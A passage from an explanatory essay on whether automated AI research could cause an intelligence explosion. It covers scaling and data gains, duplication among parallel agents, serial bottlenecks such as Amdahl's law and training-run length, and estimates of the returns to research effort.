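Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The biggest change of the period was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies almost all of today's large language models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, the Transformer's performance improved faster as computing power rose. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At about 10^22 operations, the extrapolated difference is a factor of 352. That is roughly the amount of computing that the growth trend among notable models gives for 2023, though the largest training runs that year used more.

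Chinchilla scaling also becomes more valuable in larger runs, because the old rule's error grows with size. At 2023 scale the total comes to about 3,360-fold:

- 352 from the switch to Transformers
- 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6 from everything else

The first two innovations account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 352 is extrapolated from experiments whose largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). It is sensitive to the exact difference in slope, but the two innovations still account for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues vary that difference by 25%.

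If they are right, part of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries is a couple of discoveries that became more valuable as the computing power used for training roughly quadrupled every year. Measured progress then depends on which earlier design is used as the baseline. If developers kept training the same modern design with ever more computing power and discovered nothing new, their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

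Some of the past growth in A came from larger computing budgets rather than new ideas, which makes fishing out harder to measure. The historical growth rate of A therefore overstates how fast researchers were finding new ideas, and the growth that came from larger budgets would stop if computing power stopped growing. Large gains may also be hard to spot in small experiments, because an innovation that matters a great deal at full scale can look minor in a small model.

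### Better data or better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of 3,360 of the 22,000 in the earlier estimate, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better training data is one possible explanation. Fogelson, a co-author, has since stressed that the team does not claim data must explain the gap, and that the study measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform on tasks.

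Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean all progress that computing power cannot explain. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of this progress in recent years came from data. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 with nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, mainly because its developers trained it on more data, and on data much closer to the tasks that people use to judge models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" "a bit of a misnomer".

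Millidge based this opinion on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, ran roughly this experiment, using one public training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

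Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the progress to a new model design, the Transformer. The comparison on Patel's site seems to contradict them because it starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and so leaves out that gain. In both studies, later changes to model design brought modest gains at small scale.

The experiments on Patel's site were also small. Large models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot show.

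If data has been the main source of progress, fishing out could happen simply because developers can only improve a fixed collection so much by filtering it. Most of the data sets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages. Developers can also generate artificial text or pay experts to write new material, but the study did not test how much either would help. AI researchers could be good at choosing data, since they can train small models on different selections and see which performs best. Progress might therefore speed up considerably before the gains from choosing data ran out.

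### New sets of easy gains

New methods can create new easy gains. The clearest recent case is reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and reward the attempts that succeed. Millidge counts this among the few recent improvements that really were algorithmic. It also depended on earlier progress, because there were no successes to reward until ordinary training had made models good enough to solve some of the problems by themselves. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run.

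Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, notes that progress sped up while developers' computing costs grew no faster than before, because reinforcement learning accounted for only a fraction of the total.

That saving is partly another one-time gain. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's computing power, the developer can expand it up to a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power.

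Guzey and Rischel's argument that technology advances mainly through new kinds of inventions seems to apply to AI. If β is measured while researchers are refining one method, progress would look harder than it is over a longer period. Progress could look easier than it is if the measurement spans the arrival of a new method. Transformers and reinforcement learning for reasoning are too few cases to show how often such methods arrive, or whether AIs doing research would find them sooner than people do.

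### How far software is from its limits

New methods cannot improve efficiency forever. No software will make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first do all AI research, its training could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching the limit. That is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about 20 to 53 doublings.

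Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI with human learning. A person's brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, a difference of four orders of magnitude. Because both figures are uncertain, they widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

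They then ask how much more efficient learning could be than it is in humans.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10-fold |
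| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10-fold |

The range in the first row comes from applying Chinchilla scaling to the brain. That rule calls for about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. By this standard, a much smaller brain with far more experience could perform as well using much less computing power. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

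Multiplying the rows gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. The paper lowers the top of this range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then adds the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that most of these numbers are guesses. The gains would also be much larger than any on record. The disputed 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 is a little over four orders of magnitude, and part of it came from larger budgets. Some of the remaining gains may be used up before full automation arrives, since weaker AI systems will already have found the easier improvements. But even the low estimate leaves room for 20 doublings of efficiency, so the ultimate limits of software would probably not stop progress soon after AI reaches human level.

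The range describes how much more capable AI could become with the same amount of training compute. Davidson and Houlden do not use it to estimate how little computing power human-level AI might eventually need.

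## Why adding researchers speeds progress less than proportionally

In the Jones law, duplication is the loss that comes from having many people work at once, whereas fishing out would slow research even if one person did all of it. Ten researchers working for one year put in the same total effort as one researcher working for ten, but they have to choose most of their experiments without knowing what the others will find. The lone researcher can learn from each result before choosing what to try next. λ measures the loss from duplication. Multiplying research effort by some factor multiplies the speed of progress by that factor raised to the power λ.

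| λ | Speed with 10 times the staff | Speed with 1,000 times the staff | Staff needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 63 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 times |

The column for a thousandfold increase is the most relevant to automated research, since AI companies could go from a few thousand human researchers to a few million AI ones. If λ is low, even that many AI researchers would speed up progress only modestly, which would make a capability cap easier to sustain.

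### Duplicated work, communication and crowding

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a paper are worth no more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks and combine the results.

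When researchers choose projects independently, adding more of them increases duplication. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one to test without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers would test about 9.6 different ideas on average. A hundred researchers would test about 63, so ten times the staff covers only about 6.6 times as many ideas.

In practice researchers read the same papers, and fashionable topics attract many of them at once, so their choices overlap more than random choices would. If half of the hundred researchers choose among the same five ideas, the whole group tests only about 44 ideas.

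Researchers can avoid some of this by telling each other what they are doing, but that takes time too. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. The existing staff have to train the newcomers, and the number of pairs of people who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty.

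Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague.

| Team size | Pairs | Hours each person spends talking | Hours left for work, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 39.5 | 40 |

Going from 10 people to 20 raises the team's output by 72%, and going from 20 to 40 raises it by 34%. Further hiring eventually reduces output, and a team of 80 gets almost nothing done. In the Jones law, λ is the same for any staff size, but in this example it falls from about 0.8 for the first doubling to about 0.4 for the second.

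Organisations reduce this communication burden by limiting who talks to whom. Brooks recommended a "surgical team", in which a few specialists work through a central lead. If one member of a team of 50 coordinates the other 49, the team needs only 49 links, instead of the 1,225 needed to connect every pair. But the coordinator can become a bottleneck, and specialists may never hear about a colleague's result that would have changed their plans.

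### Large fields and large teams in human science

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of crowding in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They argue that a large number of new papers can hold a field back in two ways. Readers who cannot keep up judge each new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors keep their work close to those papers. And when many new ideas arrive at once, none gets attention for long enough to build a following.

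The citation data fit this account. The most-cited 1% of electrical engineering papers received 8.6% of the field's citations when it published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept receiving citations at the same rate from year to year, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year.

Chu and Evans also used a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. The share of papers in the top 5% for disruption was much smaller in large fields. Multiplying a field's share by its number of papers roughly estimates how many highly disruptive papers it produces.

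| Papers per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundred times as many papers therefore yields about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. Counting every paper with a positive disruption score gives a 27-fold increase, or a λ of about 0.7.

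These are only loose analogies to λ, which concerns the number of researchers rather than the number of papers. Scientists whose careers depend on publishing may have split their work into more papers. Large fields also tend to be old, so part of the decline could be fishing out, where the easiest discoveries have already been made. Chu and Evans found that field size still had a significant effect after allowing for the passage of time, but they say they cannot rule out other causes.

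The size of individual teams also seems to matter. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams more often opened up new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Most of this difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it is not just due to who joins them. Large teams are still useful, since a lot of AI progress has come from developing known methods at larger scale. But the finding suggests that extra staff speed up that kind of work more than the search for a replacement for the Transformer.

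### The values that forecasters use

Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 in their Forethought paper, and say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about its value. They also assume that research labour and computing power for experiments each account for half of software progress. This halves the exponent on labour to 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Because they are so unsure, they run their model with exponents from 0.15 to 0.6. If labour's share stays at one half, that range corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 1.2.

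In this model, thirty times as many AI researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think thirty times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Speed helps more because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work, so λ does not apply. An AI company that could choose how to use its chips would therefore get more progress from fewer, faster researchers, if it could make them fast enough.

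Evidence on λ is scarce because the usual data cannot isolate it. Long-run records show how fast research effort and efficiency grew, and the ratio of those growth rates gives r, which is λ divided by β. An r of 1.2 could mean a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, or a λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.75. To tell these apart, researchers would need to observe a sudden increase in staff while the remaining problems stay equally hard.

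λ and β don't always need to be estimated separately, because their ratio, r = λ/β, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, though λ also affects how quickly. But an r measured on human researchers applies to AI only if AI systems duplicate each other's work about as much as people do. If people have a λ of 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. With the same β, a λ of 0.4 for AI researchers would lower r to 0.8, and automated research would gradually slow down. A λ of 0.8 would raise r to 1.6, and progress would accelerate faster than estimated from human data.

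### Identical minds and shared memory

AI systems doing research will probably duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will help improve AI, but that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. One source of friction is that similar models draw on the same range of solutions. Another is that many agents are hard to direct at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem.

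Trammell similarly argues that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, the copies would share the same biases. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how much AI agents can duplicate each other's work. In one experiment, 30 copies of a model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler, which translates code for a machine to run. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures.

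Anthropic expects agents' behavior to vary more in ordinary use, where they start with different information and don't all run on the same model. Developers could also make them differ on purpose. Trammell thinks that with enough investment, AI teams should eventually be more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

AIs that do research also have large advantages over human researchers in communication. Developers can copy a trained model, so they mostly avoid the training of newcomers that Brooks worried about. Copies can pass each other code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in how well researchers work in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, agents can probably divide up most economically relevant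 tasks, although their changes may conflict when they edit the same code.

AI agents also seem to be learning to organise themselves. The management scholar Mollick (2026) had expected people to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* considers this a mistake and calls organising work "just one more thing AI can learn to do". If so, Lambert's limit of a few hundred tasks a day applies mainly to human managers.

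But agents that share information easily can still fail to share the facts that matter. In another test, Anthropic had groups of four agents make a choice. Each agent had some facts that pointed to the wrong option and some that only it knew, which pointed to the right one. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups fail in much the same way, by talking mostly about what everyone already knows.

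### Experiments with teams of agents

Social scientists have studied human teams for a century, but according to *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), hardly anyone has applied that research to AI reasoning. There are now a few controlled experiments, mostly on small teams.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, giving both the same total computing budget. On average, teams did 0.3% worse. The best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could study the news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations. But every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70%, at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before.

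Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This matters for AI research because more tasks will pass that point as models improve. Kim and colleagues also estimated that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance, depending on how the team was organised. Four agents running side by side can produce only four times as many tokens as one in the same time, so the teams that needed the most tokens would have been slower than a single agent.

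However, results from teams of four are weak evidence about teams of thousands, and the models date from 2025. The study also tested whether to divide a fixed budget among several agents, not how much faster research would go if the budget grew with the team.

Anthropic tested larger groups by having 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. The fraction of proposed code changes that made it into the shared program fell as the groups grew, steeply for the older models. Eighty agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, but these often conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, worked on shared files and still completed most of their changes.

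All of the games were bad, so this experiment measures coordination better than it measures progress. But it shows coordination improving within a few generations of models, so any λ measured on one generation could soon be out of date.

Agents did much better at finding security flaws. Forty-five copies of Mythos Preview, sharing an online forum, searched 15 software projects and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. They found 266 using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. This comparison overstates the coordinated group's advantage, since about half of the flaws it found were outside the areas the separate agents were searching. Within those areas, the two groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The work is unusually easy to divide because an agent that misses a flaw does not delay the others.

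*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) looked for the best team size by having between 1 and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which the paper takes as the most efficient size. But tokens per agent is a weak measure of efficiency, because an agent can use fewer tokens simply by doing less, and the total rose with every increase in team size. The measure also leaves out the quality of the result and the time taken.

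The most direct estimate of λ for AI comes from Ord, who finds that running ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens (Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). That implies a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, close to the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden guessed. In one case, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well, but because they worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, and Clark concludes that swarms (large groups of agents) could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

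### Whether swarms can solve harder problems

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that estimates like this confuse solving problems faster with solving harder problems. Many agents can solve problems faster, but Naam finds that they do much less to increase the difficulty of the problems AI can solve. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. When Naam extrapolates to a billion agents, the gains assumed by models of an intelligence explosion are orders of magnitude larger than those the experiments suggest.

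Shared blind spots could explain such a result. If each of 100 agents independently had a 1% chance of thinking of the idea that solves a problem, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. With 1,000 agents, success would be nearly certain. But if the agents are so alike that none would ever think of the idea, adding more of them wouldn't help.

One of Naam's figures is less persuasive. Token use per OpenAI researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which would imply a λ of about 0.1. But the number of experiments depends heavily on how many chips are available, and the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments. Naam acknowledges that experimental data is limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change the conclusion.

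The best-known counterexample is from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a swarm of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). This suggests that large swarms can solve at least some extremely hard problems.

The result does not show how large λ is, because OpenAI has not shown how long a smaller group would have taken. The agents finished in 88 hours, working a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Assuming a single agent could have solved the problem at all, it would have needed about 100 years if λ were one, two and a half years if λ were 0.6, and 58 days if λ were 0.3.

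It is also unclear how much of the central idea came from the swarm. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool. Mathematics also suits swarms better than most AI research does, because a computer can check a proof, so agents can discard failed attempts without waiting for a training run.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

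With any fixed λ above zero, a large enough staff could make progress at any speed, which Trammell considers implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore proposes that a field can use only a limited amount of research effort at any moment, and that researchers beyond that limit add nothing.

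Better tools, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, can raise the ceiling. Trammell gives the example of software that lets a team of agents coordinate its work. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the ordinary model still works. If it rises more slowly, acceleration is weaker, and if it rises slowly enough, automation makes progress faster but does not keep accelerating it. We could not tell from past data which case applies, because the number of human researchers probably grew too slowly to reach the ceiling.

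Trammell suggests testing this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, for a fixed period. If every group started from the same code, each would have the same improvements left to find, so differences in their progress would show the effect of group size alone. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

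## Research steps that cannot be done in parallel

Some research steps cannot start until an earlier one has produced a result, however many researchers are available. For example, a team with a promising training method has to see how it performs in a medium-sized model before deciding what to change for a large one. Such steps are serial, and the time they take is called serial time. Extra researchers are less useful when they duplicate each other's work, but a serial step can leave them with nothing to do until the result arrives.

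A company with enough chips could try to avoid waiting for each result by running every possible follow-up experiment in advance. Suppose each experiment could point to any of three follow-ups. Researchers who wait for each result need only ten experiments to complete a chain of ten. Running every possible chain at once would take 1 + 3 + 9 + ... + 3^9, or 29,524 experiments. Looking one step ahead may be worthwhile, since four experiments at once replace two in a row, but each further step roughly triples the number of experiments.

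Trammell notes that more computing power lets researchers run more series of experiments side by side, but that only technological advances, such as faster chips, shorten each series. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might finish the most easily divided tasks first and then have to wait for experiments done one after another. They could delay this wait by reusing old data or by investing in equipment to run more experiments at once.

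### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the same problem for programs that run on several processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a faster method speeds up a fraction f of it by a factor of S. That part now takes f/S, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, f/S approaches zero, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f). In a hypothetical 100-day research cycle, an experiment that nobody can shorten takes 10 days, and AI speeds up the other 90.

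| Speed-up of the other 90 days | Length of the cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 days | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 10 times |

Most of the benefit comes early, just as it does when AI can improve only one component of training.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a serial chain of insights, each depending on the last, science can go at most ten times faster, and a century of progress would take at least ten years. The paper presents this as matching Amodei's whole range, but five years would require a twentyfold speed-up and a serial share of no more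 than 5%. The limit also depends heavily on the assumed split between routine work and insight, since a serial share of 1% would allow a hundredfold speed-up.

Amdahl's law also treats the slow part as fixed. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses the law to argue that even infinitely powerful AI would speed up science by only a limited amount, but calls the analysis simplistic because the bottlenecks may change. If researchers could do the ten-day experiment in five days, the limit in the example would double to twenty.

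Some research steps may have to be done one after another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) discusses problems that are inherently serial, such as certain cellular automata, which are grids of cells whose state at each step depends on the state before. For the hardest of these automata, no known method reaches the final state much sooner by using more processors. Nobody has shown how much of AI research is inherently serial.

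### More copies or faster thinking

AI could add to research labour by supplying more researchers or faster ones. More researchers can divide up independent tasks, but they cannot shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Faster researchers finish both kinds of work sooner. Once an experiment is running, though, neither more researchers nor faster ones can make it finish sooner.

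For example, a 100-day project might consist of 50 days of coding that a team can divide up, 30 days of dependent reasoning and 20 days of waiting for experiments. Fifty times as many researchers, with no duplicated work, would cut the coding to one day and the project to 51 days. Researchers who think and work fifty times as fast would cut the project to 21.6 days. Having both would save only about one more day, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting.

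More agents may not complete a chain of insights any faster, but an agent that reaches each insight sooner would. This weakens the claim in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that the logical structure of discovery, rather than the capability of AI, limits science.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) explore how much speed might matter by imagining three AI companies with the same total computing power, equal to ten million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

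| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of staff | Nobody above today's median | Like a leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company that has 200,000 AI researchers for one year, each as good as the best humans and fifty times as fast. Working around the clock accounts for about a factor of three of that speed.

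Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp has more working time than NormalCorp by about the same factor, and its increase in staff is even larger. They therefore expect it to make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about twenty times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would do only a little better, has to explain why extra time stops helping much at roughly the speed of human thought. Aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people could make the same comparison, with a human company in place of AutomatedCorp.

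One possible explanation is that a week is too short to start many projects, so SlowCorp may lose more from having less time than AutomatedCorp gains from having more. The balance between labour and computing power may matter too. A farmer who loses 99% of the water supply will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual supply won't help much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI, because the computing power used in research has already grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either input useless. They also allow for heavy duplication in the larger company by assuming that λ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as the staff grows.

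The twentyfold figure is still an intuition, and it leaves out one serial constraint, the time it takes to train a model. A literal AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years training a model on 50,000 chips. A real company with fast AI researchers would have to fit the same training into about five weeks, using 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore AutomatedCorp's extra time for training, so their estimate assumes that developers can finish computing work sooner by using more chips. By Amdahl's law, a twentyfold speed-up is possible only if no more than 5% of the research cycle has a fixed length.

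### How long a training run takes

The training run is the most important step that might have a fixed length. A leading model took about three months to train in 2025, and Chan and colleagues say that runs can now take longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects them to stop growing around 2027, at roughly nine months.

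Training runs have a best length, beyond which a developer would do better to wait and start a shorter run with better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improvements raise the value of each day of training at a continuous rate g. The value of a run of length T that has to finish on a given date is then proportional to T · e^(−gT), which is highest when T is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. These rates make g about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months.

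Faster progress would favour shorter runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give a best length of about one month. So three months is partly a commercial choice, although a shorter run on the same chips also uses less computing power.

Adding chips can make up for some of that, but only up to a point. At each training step, chips process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters, and the next step can't start until the adjustment is done. Within a step, the calculations for each layer need the output of the layer before. If a run needed a million steps and each took at least a second, it would last at least eleven and a half days, however many chips it used.

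*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how much computing fits into a three-month training run. With most of the technology available at the time, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data in runs of more than about 10^28 operations. Delays in moving data would make runs of more than about 10^31 operations impossible. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, and models with fewer but wider layers would make each step quicker, but both may be hard to achieve without making training less effective. The same delays would make it harder to finish a smaller run in a few days.

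### Whether retraining would block acceleration

If every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, AI researchers might invent better methods much faster than they could benefit from them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not stop it.

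The note starts from an estimate that, once AI does all AI research, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. In the Jones law, this means λ exceeds β by 0.2. To get through whole generations twice as fast, a developer also has to halve training time. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise speed up very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

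Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model, in which retraining causes much longer delays. The model starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and algorithms are doubling in efficiency roughly every month, about ten times faster than when Forethought wrote the note. The table shows how many months the model's curve takes to reach infinity. These figures are useful only for comparison.

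| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The 20% estimate assumes developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. The last column assumes automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days. Forethought therefore considers an explosion within ten months unlikely unless developers have already cut training to a month or less, or can improve AI a great deal without retraining it.

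Even the spreadsheet may understate the delay, because in it, developers can always add training to an existing model instead of starting from scratch. It also assigns half of the computing power to retraining, so some of the delay comes from having less computing power for research rather than from waiting.

### Ways around long training runs

Developers can avoid many long runs by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training. They can give it more reinforcement learning, better instructions or better tools, often in much less time than a new model would take. But these gains may run out while the underlying model stays the same. Ord gives the example of an AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions. The AI might find some improvements, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that it would keep finding them indefinitely without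 changes to the model. Reinforcement learning for reasoning shows that later training can do more than make small adjustments, though part of its success was a one-time gain.

The other approach is to make new runs shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a developer who makes training thirty times more efficient. The developer could make runs three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. Measured in doublings, about a third of the gain goes to shortening runs.

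This only works if the more efficient run finishes sooner. A method that needs fewer training steps saves time directly, but one that only reduces the arithmetic in each step saves little time once most of the step is spent moving data between chips. Forethought acknowledges in its retraining note that retraining could cause much longer delays if developers cannot divide up the training work well enough.

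Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much time-intensive processes could hold back AI progress, and that it is unclear how much either workaround can help. They suggest that governments collect data on the problem from AI companies. Ord proposes requiring companies to report their generation times, meaning how long one cycle of AI improving AI takes.

Generation time determines whether growth could theoretically become infinite in a finite time. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into six months. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could keep shrinking towards zero, and shows that any minimum generation time rules out this kind of growth. Progress could still be extremely fast. With a minimum of one month, twelve generations would fit into a year, and if each doubled efficiency,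 efficiency would increase 4,096-fold. At the recent pace of one doubling every four and a half to nine months, it increases between 2.5-fold and about sixfold in a year.

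## Measured returns to research effort in AI and other software

Fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Most estimates of r for AI and other software lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of their ranges include 1. Small choices about data and method can therefore change whether an estimate is above 1.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

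Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β if efficiency and effort have both grown steadily. In the Jones law, the growth rate of efficiency is θ · A^(−β) · E^λ. Growing effort raises this rate, and growing difficulty lowers it. The rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel:

λ · (growth rate of E) = β · (growth rate of A)

Dividing both sides by β and by the growth rate of E gives:

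r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

The density of computer chips grew 35% a year while research effort grew 6.7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density.

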